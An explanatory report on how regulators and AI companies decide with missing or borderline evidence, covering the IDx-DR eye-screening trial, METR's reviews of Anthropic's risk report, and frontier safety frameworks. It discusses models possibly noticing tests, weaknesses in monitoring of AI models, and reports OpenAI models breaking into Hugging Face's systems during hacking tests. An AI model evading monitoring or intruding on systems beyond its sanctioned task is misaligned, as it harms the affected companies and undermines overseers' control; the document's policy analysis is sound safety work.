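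A single cutoff weakens the mechanism, because developers gain nothing from points beyond the cutoff. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 70 to 100, the cutoff is 80, and the regulator considers wrong approvals and wrong refusals equally bad. Two thirds of developers deserve approval, so if none of them publishes, the regulator's best choice is to approve them all. No developer then has a reason to publish, and the third who score below 80 are approved too. A regulator can prevent this by announcing in advance that it will refuse any application without results.

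Boyan Jovanovic's *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (1982) dropped the assumption that publishing is free. Suppose scores again run from 0 to 100, and publishing costs a developer the equivalent of $c$ points. If everyone below some score $s$ stays silent, the regulator's estimate for them is $s/2$. A developer at $s$ is indifferent between publishing and staying silent when $s - c = s/2$, so $s = 2c$. With a cost of 10 points, developers below 20 stay silent. With a cost of 30, everyone below 60 stays silent, and a regulator who read silence as zero would badly misjudge a developer with 55.

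For AI companies, disclosing evidence often means revealing a secret. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that it could speed up other AI developers. Such evidence would help a competitor whether it was good or bad news about safety, so a reader can't infer much from the redactions alone. But a company with bad news could give the same reason.

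Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) considers evidence that may not exist. A developer who never ran a test cannot prove it, so developers with bad results can stay silent and pass for untested. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If 90 percent of developers have a score, those below about 24 stay silent, and roughly two in three silent developers are hiding a score. If only half have a score, those below about 41 stay silent, but fewer than one in three silent developers are hiding one. Silence is therefore weaker evidence of a bad result where testing is rare, but rare testing also lets developers hide scores that are only moderately below average.

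A regulator can counter this by requiring developers to register tests before they run them. Once the regulator knows that a result exists, a developer's failure to report it is stronger evidence that the result was poor.

### Missing eye images in the IDx-DR trial

Medical trials have had rules for missing results for much longer than AI evaluation has. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial of IDx-DR, software that looks for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten US primary care clinics in 2017. Clinic staff with four hours of training photographed each patient's eyes, and the software gave one of three results: more than mild disease detected, more than mild disease not detected, or images not good enough. Specialist photographers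 took a separate set of images, which experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded without seeing the software's results.

The company that made IDx-DR paid for the trial but could not withhold bad results. An outside firm locked the software before the trial started and prevented the company from accessing the images and results until the end.

The researchers fixed the criteria in advance, with input from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). For sensitivity, the share of diseased patients that the software finds, they set a minimum of 75 percent and a target of 85 percent. The results had to rule out a sensitivity below the minimum, which in practice meant that the lower end of the 95 percent interval had to be above 75 percent. For specificity, the share of patients without the disease that the software correctly clears, the minimum was 77.5 percent and the target was 82.5 percent.

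Sensitivity came out at 87.2 percent, with an interval from 81.8 to 91.2, and specificity at 90.7 percent, with an interval from 88.3 to 92.7. The software therefore met both criteria. (For sensitivity, only the estimate itself is above the target of 85, since the interval extends below it.)

These figures leave out 73 of the 892 people who completed all procedures. For 40 of them, the reading centre had not completed a grading, so nobody knew whether the software was right. The other 33 had a grading, but the software could not read their images. Ten of those 33 had the disease.

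Abràmoff and colleagues recalculated the results with all 40 ungraded patients counted against the software. Sensitivity fell to 80.7 percent, which is below the target, but the confidence interval still excluded 75 percent. Their recalculation did not include the 33 patients with unreadable images. The published figures imply that about 16 of the 40 ungraded patients were counted as missed cases, so sensitivity can be calculated again with the ten unreadable patients who had the disease added to them.

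| Treatment of missing cases | Diseased patients found | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 173 of 198 | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2 |
| Ungraded patients counted against the software | 173 of about 214 | 80.7% | 76.7–84.2 |
| Unreadable patients also counted as missed | 173 of about 224 | about 77% | about 71–82 |

The first two rows are the published results, and the last is a reconstruction with a Wilson interval. In the last row, the interval no longer excludes a sensitivity of 75 percent, so the trial would have failed. The middle row is also closer to failing than it looks, because a Wilson interval for 173 out of 214 starts at almost exactly 75 percent, somewhat lower than the published interval.

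The rule for handling missing results is part of the system's performance because it determines whether patients with unreadable results count as missed. If the clinic sends them home, it misses ten people with the disease. If it refers them all to an eye specialist, it catches those ten but also makes 23 unnecessary referrals. Counting the referrals as positive results and leaving out the ungraded patients gives a sensitivity of 183 out of 208, or 88 percent, and lowers specificity from 89.5 to about 86 percent before statistical adjustment.

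The results were probably not missing at random. Among the 73 excluded patients, 48 percent had a cloudy lens or one that nobody could grade, compared with 10 percent of the rest. Black participants made up 47 percent of the excluded group and 28 percent of the others, although the paper reports no significant difference by race. A clinic that sees many older patients with cataracts should expect a higher share of unreadable images than the trial average of 4 percent.

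The FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, partly on the strength of this trial. It was the first AI system in any field of medicine authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. The FDA limited the authorisation to adults aged 22 or older without a previous diagnosis of the disease, the same group that the trial had enrolled. *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, a review of AI models for the disease, cites a Dutch study that found sensitivities from 79 to 91 percent depending on the grading standard. That 12-point spread is wider than the drop of about 10 points from the first row of the table to the last, so the grading standard is at least as large a source of doubt as the missing patients.

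### METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic

The IDx-DR researchers could count what was missing, but reviewers of the most capable AI models often can't, because nobody has a complete list of the tests needed to assess those models' risks.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on catastrophic risks from its models. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It also lists limitations, including the possibility that models notice they are being tested more often than Anthropic believes.

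Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this part for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or its training of the models to behave well. That reason may no longer hold for the next, more capable model.

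They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". There is no contradiction here, since a best guess can be low while the range of plausible values stays wide, as with Birch's 82 percent. One reason for the verdict was that they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. To see why this matters, suppose someone starts with a 10 percent chance that the risk is high, and the methods never raise a false alarm. If they catch a high risk nine times in ten, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 1 percent. If they catch it three times in ten, finding nothing lowers it only to about 7 percent. (The numbers are made up, but the size of the difference is typical.)

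Jurkovic and colleagues had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples that the public version leaves out. After seeing those examples, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The withheld evidence was unfavourable to Anthropic, as the unravelling argument would predict. But Anthropic also had a legitimate reason to withhold some of it, which was to keep specific weaknesses of the monitoring out of search indexes and training data, where future models could pick them up. The reviewers still judged the overall risk to be low, presumably because that judgement rested mostly on the limits of the models.

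The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light, since it relied only on the internal report. Anthropic could redact their text or veto its publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A veto can still create the problem that Dye described, because the public can't tell a suppressed review from one that nobody wrote. Anthropic also had a veto over the review of the Opus 4.6 report, but it let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way. If Anthropic had used that veto, people would have noticed that the review never appeared.

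Two weeks after the misalignment review, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which it had much more access to internal data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Even with extensive access, METR could not say which side of the threshold the models were on. The accompanying assessment of research at Anthropic gives part of the reason. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to interpret it. Letting an independent reviewer see withheld evidence therefore doesn't resolve ambiguity in the evidence itself.

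### Who should bear the burden of proof

When evidence is missing, the decision depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the developer bears it, the regulator refuses approval unless the evidence shows that the system meets the requirement. If the burden is on the regulator instead, the system goes ahead unless someone shows that it falls short.

The main argument for putting the burden of proof on developers is about incentives. If developers could get approval without evidence, a company that suspected its model had dangerous skills would be better off not testing for them. Developers also have the model, the staff who understand it and usually the money to test it. Refusing approval when evidence is missing protects people who have no say in the decision, such as patients whose tumours a bad program would miss.

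But refusing approval can also harm patients. Fewer than half of people with diabetes in the US get eye examinations as often as doctors recommend, according to Abràmoff and colleagues, and more than 24,000 Americans lose their sight to the disease each year. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists examining eyes directly found 33, 34 and 73 percent of cases by the same grading standard. Comparisons between studies are rough, but even the worst-case estimate for IDx-DR, about 77 percent, is above all three. A regulator who refused the system until every missing image was recovered would have denied patients a tool that was probably better than what they had.

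A strict burden of proof is also hardest on small developers. The trial's design required at least 149 patients with the disease and 682 without it. Those minimums were set by statistics, so a start-up would need as many patients as a multinational. A regulator could lower the cost with shared test sets or publicly funded testing. Lowering the standard of evidence for small companies would be a mistake, because a missed diagnosis does the same harm whichever company sold the software.

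The objection is harder to answer when nobody can perform the test. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on tests of good behaviour, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. If a law required proof that a model would never resist control, every developer would fail, however careful, so the requirement would amount to a ban.

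A ban may be the right policy if the possible harm is bad enough, and Cotra notes that a number of researchers and industry leaders want to slow AI development soon. But legislators should argue for a ban openly rather than impose it through a testing requirement nobody can meet. If they don't want a ban, they have to say what weaker evidence they will accept and what safeguards they will require to make up for what that evidence leaves unknown. Developers should still have to explain why they skipped any test they could have run.

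## How AI companies treat models close to a dangerous capability level

The companies that build the most capable AI models largely set their own burden of proof through frontier safety frameworks. These policies state which dangerous abilities a company looks for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such a policy. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the first three to adopt one, and all three have since had to decide what to do with a model close to a dangerous capability level.

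### From a threat to a decision

The three companies follow roughly the same steps, and biological weapons are the best example because the companies have worked on them longest.

A company begins with a threat model, an account of how an AI model could contribute to severe harm. For example, someone with a science degree might try and fail to grow a known pathogen, and a chatbot might then work out what went wrong. The company defines the capability level by describing the ability a model would need to contribute in this way. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under Californian and EU law, a model reaches the second of three tiers when it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a "Critical Capability Level" is the minimal set of abilities a model would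 need to cause severe harm along a particular path.

Testing directly for a dangerous capability level would mean helping novices make weapons. Testers instead use proxy tests, such as questions about failed laboratory experiments, and give each one a numerical cutoff. Specialists weigh the scores alongside other evidence and judge whether the model has reached the level. If it has, the company adds safeguards, such as filters on dangerous answers and better protection against theft of the model. Senior people then decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

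A model can exceed every numerical cutoff on the proxy tests without reaching the capability level described in words, since a novice needs more than good answers about failed experiments.

For this reason OpenAI uses some proxy tests to rule a level out but not to establish that a model has reached it. In a made-up example, 95 percent of models at the level would exceed a test's cutoff, but so would 60 percent of models below it. If a new model initially has a 30 percent chance of being at the level, a score below the cutoff lowers that chance to about 5 percent, while a score above it raises the chance only to about 40 percent. As models get better at tests in general, more models below the level exceed the cutoff, so a high score becomes weaker evidence that a model has reached the level.

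### What changed in the current frameworks

Anthropic has changed its framework the most. Until February 2026, it committed to fixed sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), for models that reached certain thresholds, regardless of what other companies did. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

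Anthropic also no longer tries to name in advance the tests that will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report that makes a case for how large the risk is and whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report. If their case relies heavily on comparing Anthropic's models with those of competitors, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects part of the board, must also approve it.

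According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who developed the original idea with METR, one goal was to make companies work urgently on safeguards. A company that has promised not to train a more capable model without certain protections has a strong reason to build them, and that reason is weaker if the company has instead promised to publish an argument. Anthropic tries to compensate with public goals for its safety work.

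The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, High and Critical. It dropped the Low and Medium levels of the 2023 original. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced another rewrite in August 2026 because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical levels.

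Google DeepMind kept its Critical levels in its April 2026 version and added Tracked Capability Levels for risks that are significant but less severe.

### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, although it had not found that the model had reached the capability threshold that required them. That threshold concerned help for people with a basic technical background who want to make or obtain biological or chemical weapons.

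Part of the evidence came from a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring biological weapons. A control group had only the internet, while other participants could also use a Claude model. Graders scored the plans, and Anthropic calculated the "uplift" by dividing the average score of participants who had the model by the control group's average. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher than the control group. Anthropic had ruled out that earlier models had reached the threshold, but it concluded that it could not do so for Claude Opus 4.

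An uplift ratio is hard to compare with a cutoff. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each group has eight people, the control group averages 20 points out of 100, the model group averages 44, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 15. The uplift is 2.2, but its 95 percent interval runs from about 1.2 to 3.9. More than four fifths of the variance comes from the control group, because a five-point error is a much larger share of 20 than of 44.

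The ratio also has a ceiling because scores cannot exceed 100. If the control group scores 20, no model can achieve an uplift above 5. If better search engines raise the control group's score to 40, the ceiling drops to 2.5. No model could then exceed a company's existing cutoff of 3, however dangerous the model was.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that applied to Claude Opus 4 allowed Anthropic to release a model if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, in which case ASL-2 safeguards were appropriate, or if it had passed a threshold and Anthropic had put ASL-3 safeguards in place. Neither condition quite fits a model that is close to a threshold and may have passed it. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as if it had passed a threshold.

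The phrase "sufficiently far away" creates a guard band of unspecified width. Anthropic could protect the model without first proving it was dangerous, but outsiders couldn't tell in advance which results would count as far enough. Anthropic still had to confirm that the model didn't need protections stronger than ASL-3, but this should be easier than ruling out the need for ASL-3 itself when a model is borderline for that level.

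Under its current policy, which has no such two-way rule, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against known chemical and biological weapons.

### ChatGPT agent and GPT-4o

OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. The company had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the system as High in biology and switched on the corresponding safeguards. OpenAI describes this as a general practice in its governance framework, which says the company has treated models as over a cutoff when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence.

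A year earlier, OpenAI had handled a borderline case differently. Under its first framework, it rated each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in several categories. GPT-4o, released in 2024, was rated Low for biological threats. Given ten attempts at each hacking task, it solved 19 percent of the high-school tasks, none of the college tasks and 1 percent of the professional ones. For persuasion, however, OpenAI found that the model's text marginally crossed into Medium. Its political messages were no more persuasive than human-written ones overall, but they did better in a few instances.

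OpenAI measured GPT-4o as slightly past a cutoff and reported it as past, but it lacked the evidence to say where ChatGPT agent stood relative to one. The stakes were also different. OpenAI could release a Medium model, so reporting a marginal crossing had little consequence, whereas a High rating required expensive safeguards. OpenAI deserves credit for taking the cautious option with ChatGPT agent despite that expense.

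A persuasion result like GPT-4o's would no longer produce a rating under the Preparedness Framework, because OpenAI removed persuasion as a category, along with the Medium level, in April 2025. OpenAI's governance framework covers harmful manipulation, but the company calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. That may well be right for influence campaigns, which depend on what people do with a model over months, but it means nobody has to decide whether a new model is just over the threshold.

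### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

A company that tests a model today needs to know whether an improved version will become dangerous before the next tests. Google DeepMind (2024) built its first framework around this problem and proposed running "early warning evaluations" often enough to warn the company before a model reaches a Critical level. The current framework sets an alert threshold at the point where a model might reach the Critical level before DeepMind's next assessment.

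If a single test score measured the danger, DeepMind could set the alert at

$$A = T - g\,\Delta t - w$$

where $T$ is the score at the Critical level, $g$ the number of points that models gain per month, $\Delta t$ the months until the next assessment and $w$ a guard band for measurement error. With a Critical level at 80, gains of 3 points a month, assessments every four months and a guard band of 5, the alert belongs at 63. If progress doubles to 6 points a month, the alert has to drop to 51, or DeepMind has to test every two months.

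DeepMind doesn't publish such a formula, and its alerts can also rest on expert assessments. But its framework allows for both more frequent tests and a different alert threshold if faster progress makes the buffer too small.

Gemini 2.5 Pro reached DeepMind's alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025. DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the Critical Capability Level, but that a revised version might do so within months. It stepped up its testing and began preparing safeguards sooner. The alert threshold let the company respond to a model that was close to the critical level without treating it as if it had already reached it.

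The weak point in DeepMind's process is that it may move an alert threshold after a model sets off the alert. It may do this if it finds that the model is still far from the Critical level and that the risks are acceptable. Moving the threshold is reasonable if the test turned out to be easier than intended. But unless DeepMind publishes the old threshold, the new one and the reason for the change, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it moved the threshold for that reason or because a model had crossed it.

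Anthropic's first policy included a buffer for a sixfold scale-up of its models. In October 2024, the company admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that buffer, and that its methods could not predict buffers confidently, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). It had relied on rough predictions instead. The formula above has the same problem because $g$ is a forecast and new abilities may appear suddenly.

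Unlike alert thresholds, DeepMind's new Tracked Capability Levels have their own safeguards. DeepMind considers that a model at a Tracked level already poses a significant risk, even if it never comes near the Critical level.

### What replaces a test that has become too easy

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, contains four tests for the High level in biology. Most of the cutoffs are the score of an expert who does better than 80 percent of their colleagues.

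| Test | Basis of the cutoff | Cutoff | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 36 virologists | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published lab protocols, 108 questions | 19 scientists | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge, 60 questions | Experts' most common answers | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished lab protocols, 156 questions | 12 scientists | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

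Astra exceeded three of the four cutoffs when refusals were counted as correct. OpenAI concluded that it should, as a precaution, treat the model as High, but added that trials in real laboratories might still change this conclusion. OpenAI suspects that two of the three tests Astra passed are saturated and may retire them.

In the hands-on test, Astra gave the equivalent of 38 correct answers and refused or only partly answered another 16 questions. Because of this missing evidence, its full score could be anywhere from 63 to 90 percent. It needed to get ten of those 16 questions right to reach the cutoff. OpenAI used the upper end of the range, which is the right choice when a cutoff marks dangerous capability.

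OpenAI's safety training created most of this gap, because Astra refuses more often than earlier models on some of these tests. Refusals make a model safer to release but also make its abilities harder to measure. For the Critical level, OpenAI avoided this problem by reporting results from a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse. It could presumably do the same for the hands-on questions.

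The test on published protocols is the only one that Astra did not pass. Even on that test, which has 108 questions, the one-sided 95 percent upper confidence limit on its score is about 53.3 percent, just under the cutoff of 54 percent.

That calculation also assumes that the cutoff is exact, but OpenAI estimated it from 19 people. The problem is worse for the unpublished protocols. If the 12 scientists were a random sample, there is a 7 percent chance ($0.8^{12}$) that all of them are below the true 80th percentile of such experts, in which case even the best score in the group would be too low a cutoff. OpenAI would have to test more scientists to fix this, because giving the model a longer test wouldn't make the cutoff more accurate.

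For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI used four tests of skills such as predicting how a change to a protein affects what it does. It set three of the cutoffs with the help of a survey of 14 outside experts and acknowledged that setting them was difficult. Astra scored well below most of the cutoffs. It came closest on a test of packaging viruses used in gene therapy, scoring 0.53 against a provisional cutoff of 0.60. These results are less objective than they look, because a good deal of expert judgement went into the cutoffs before anyone ran the tests.

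### From "cannot rule out" to "reached"

Existing cybersecurity tests were close to useless for measuring Astra. OpenAI retired two tests it had used for the High level because models were scoring at or near the maximum. On ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100 percent even at the lowest effort setting. OpenAI suspected that the score was inflated, since the model could recall past flaws from its training.

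OpenAI therefore ran trials on real software. Its experts watched Astra attack a browser and an operating system but were not allowed to give it any ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this copy lacked some of the usual protections, so they gave Astra the official release, and it broke into that after another 12 hours. It also found previously unknown flaws in the operating system and used them to gain higher privileges within 12 hours.

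On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities, and was pausing any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. After more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that Astra had reached that level. The company released the model two days later but restricted its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group.

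The evidence was mixed. Irregular, an outside security firm, tested Astra on 226 challenges. Astra solved 86, but Irregular observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target. One of OpenAI's two definitions of Critical refers to working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI has not specified how many. OpenAI could have used this as a reason to place Astra below Critical, but it judged that its own trials were enough evidence.

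Anthropic has found automated AI research harder to assess. In February 2026 it found that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for this capability, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required "more subjective" assessments than it would like, including the staff survey with the missing answer described earlier. It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Its policy required a similar analysis only for models past the threshold, so this was another precaution, though a less burdensome one than new security measures.

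Under Anthropic's current policy, models cross the threshold if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress runs at twice its earlier pace for reasons that plausibly include automation. The results for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, suggest that the second condition is harder to measure than it sounds. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on that model's system card, Anthropic combined hundreds of benchmarks into one score per model and compared the recent rate of improvement with the earlier one.

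The ratio of recent to earlier progress depended on where Anthropic placed the break between the two periods. It was 1.86 with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, 2.00 at Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.28 at Claude Opus 4.6. Read as the pace of progress, the ratio could therefore put the same model below, at or far above a doubling. The score for Mythos Preview was also uncertain, because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. Anthropic's judgement that human researchers were responsible for the faster progress mattered more than the ratio, and it cannot be tested with a benchmark.

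DeepMind also uses evidence other than tests to assess this risk. It may consider how much AI has sped up its own research. This assumes, reasonably, that outsiders won't put much more effort into such research than DeepMind does.

At this point a close result and missing evidence become hard to tell apart. The range for Mythos Preview includes the cutoff, as it would for a close result, but it is wide because hard benchmarks do not exist. One way to distinguish the two is to ask whether more of the same evidence would reduce the uncertainty. More questions would do so for the model that scored 78.5 against a cutoff of 80, but another thousand easy questions would not help Anthropic assess Mythos Preview. Surveying more employees would help only if employees can judge the model's capabilities.

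### Is it right to assume the worst?

The argument for precaution is that if wrongly treating a model as safe is far worse than adding unnecessary safeguards, a company should add them even when the danger is unlikely. "We cannot rule it out" roughly expresses this rule. The rule worked for Astra, because if OpenAI had waited for proof, it would have spent more than three weeks working with a Critical model under weaker controls.

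Those weeks matter because a model can do damage before its release. That same summer, other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Astra was not involved, but the incident made it much harder to argue that internal testing is harmless.

However, the safeguards delay development and disrupt other work. After the incident and the first findings on Astra, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it monitors. It also expects the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including network defense. If a company assumed the worst about every model, these burdens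 would eventually lead it to disregard its own warnings or stop looking for them.

A less obvious drawback is that a company can treat a model as dangerous instead of finding out whether it is. More than a year after releasing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI was still describing High in biology as a precautionary classification. Once the safeguards are in place, the company gains little from an expensive laboratory trial, especially one that might confirm the danger. But a health ministry deciding how much to spend on screening orders of synthetic DNA would still need to know whether chatbots really help novices, which a precautionary classification doesn't establish.

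Precaution also works only while a company has further safeguards to apply. Anthropic had ASL-3 protections available for Claude Opus 4, so it could assume the model needed them. For models that could automate research, Anthropic recommends security against the best-resourced state attackers, but it does not promise to reach that standard on its own. When caution would mean stopping development, a company has a much stronger motive to decide that it can rule out the danger.

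The people who decide how to treat a model close to a dangerous capability level mostly work for the company that built it. Anthropic's policy requires it to get an outside review if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if a Risk Report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits information important for judging the risk. A review for the Trust can stay private, and Anthropic itself decides whether a model has passed the threshold. METR published several reviews in 2026, but Anthropic could have vetoed at least two of them. Outside auditors with a legal mandate would be a stronger check.

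### How outsiders rate the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit SaferAI, gives the most detailed ratings of companies' safety frameworks. It scores twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria, mostly adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 51 percent.

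| Area | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |

The last row matters most for models near a cutoff because it covers how much risk a company will tolerate and how it turns that tolerance into measurable limits. Companies could improve their governance a lot by copying each other, but not their risk analysis, where even the combined best practices reach only 28 percent. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining a risk tolerance, including OpenAI at 16 percent.

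Stelling and colleagues also criticise wording such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which leaves companies free to decide almost anything when a model is close to a dangerous capability level. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic documented anything like a dedicated risk officer. Several companies measure their risk against their competitors', which could let standards slip across the industry. OpenAI, for example, may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, although it promises to announce the change and to stay more protective than the rival. DeepMind may count a model's added risk as low if similar models with few safeguards are already public.

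These scores measure what companies have written down, which can differ from what they do. OpenAI's handling of Astra was stricter than its vague definitions required, and another company could write a precise framework and ignore it. The scoring also involved subjective judgement, so a gap of a few points between two companies means little. The scores don't cover the 2026 versions.

Reviewers see improvements in those newer versions but no solution to the problem of companies assessing themselves. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, welcomes the Tracked levels but calls the new governance section thin and notes that DeepMind still relies on internal judgement. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, considers the Risk Reports valuable even though they depend largely on Anthropic's reporting about itself. On balance,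 GovAI would rather a company be honest about its constraints than retain commitments it won't follow, but it fears that other developers will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

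## Whether a small shortfall should be fixable after the decision

A company that suspects its model is past a danger cutoff can add safeguards on its own, but when an applicant misses a requirement cutoff, the regulator decides what happens next. If the tumour program finds 890 of 1,000 tumours and needs to find 900, the regulator can refuse it, ask for more evidence, let the developer fix it and resubmit, or approve it conditionally. Conditional approval allows the program to be used now but gives the developer a list of defects to repair by a deadline.

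| Response | Safety | Delay | Incentives for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Nobody uses a program below the cutoff | Longest, since the developer has to apply again | Test thoroughly before applying, but also hide defects |
| Ask for more evidence | Nobody uses it until the doubt is resolved | The time it takes to run more tests | Measure better, or keep testing until luck helps |
| Fix and resubmit | Nobody uses it until the repair works | The time for the repair and a retest | Repair quickly, but perhaps apply too early and let the regulator find the faults |
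| Approve conditionally | Patients face a known defect until the repair | None | Be just good enough to get in, then repair only if the deadline is credible |

The best response depends on why the program fell short. If it was unlucky with the scans, more scans will help and a repair won't. Suppose the developer tests it on 4,000 more and the regulator counts all 5,000 together. A program with a true rate of 90.5 percent then reaches 90 percent about 70 percent of the time, and one with a true rate of 89 does so less than 1 percent of the time. (If a new set of 1,000 scans simply replaced the old one, the weaker program would pass about one time in six.)

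If the developer instead finds that 60 of the 110 missed tumours were on scans from one brand of machine, more testing would mostly confirm what is already known. The developer should fix the problem, and the regulator has to decide whether anyone may use the program in the meantime.

### Conditional status for US defence suppliers

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, uses its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to set out how suppliers must protect sensitive but unclassified information, such as technical drawings. The scheme isn't about AI, but it separates small defects, serious defects and missing evidence more explicitly than the AI schemes described so far.

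Level 2 of the scheme has 110 security requirements. Under the *CMMC Scoring Methodology* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, a supplier starts with 110 points and loses some for each requirement it does not meet. It loses 5 points if the gap could lead to significant exploitation of its network or theft of the information, 3 if the effect is specific and confined, and 1 if the effect is limited or indirect. The regulation lists 42 five-point requirements, 14 three-point ones, and two for which the supplier loses 3 or 5 points depending on how much it has done. A supplier that has done nothing scores −203.

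A supplier that meets every requirement gets final status. The rule for those that don't, in CustomsMobile's *Plan of Action and Milestones requirements*, a copy of the regulation from December 2025, offers conditional status on these terms:

- The score is at least 80 percent of the maximum, or 88 points.
- Every open gap is worth one point, except that a supplier may leave open a three-point gap for encryption that it uses but that lacks official validation.
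- None of six named requirements is open. One of these is the system security plan, which describes each information system that the assessment covers.
- A second assessment confirms within 180 days that the supplier has closed every gap. Otherwise the conditional status expires.

The department explained in the Federal Register (2025) that it can award a contract to a supplier with conditional status, so the status has commercial value from the first day. The table applies the terms to seven invented suppliers that meet all the other requirements.

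| The supplier's gaps | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 22 one-point gaps, none on the list of six | 88 | Conditional status |
| 23 such gaps | 87 | No status |
| One five-point gap | 105 | No status |
| Encryption in use but without official validation | 107 | Conditional status |
| Multi-factor login for administrators and remote users only | 107 | No status |
| No escorts for visitors | 109 | No status |
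| No up-to-date system security plan | None | The assessment cannot be completed |

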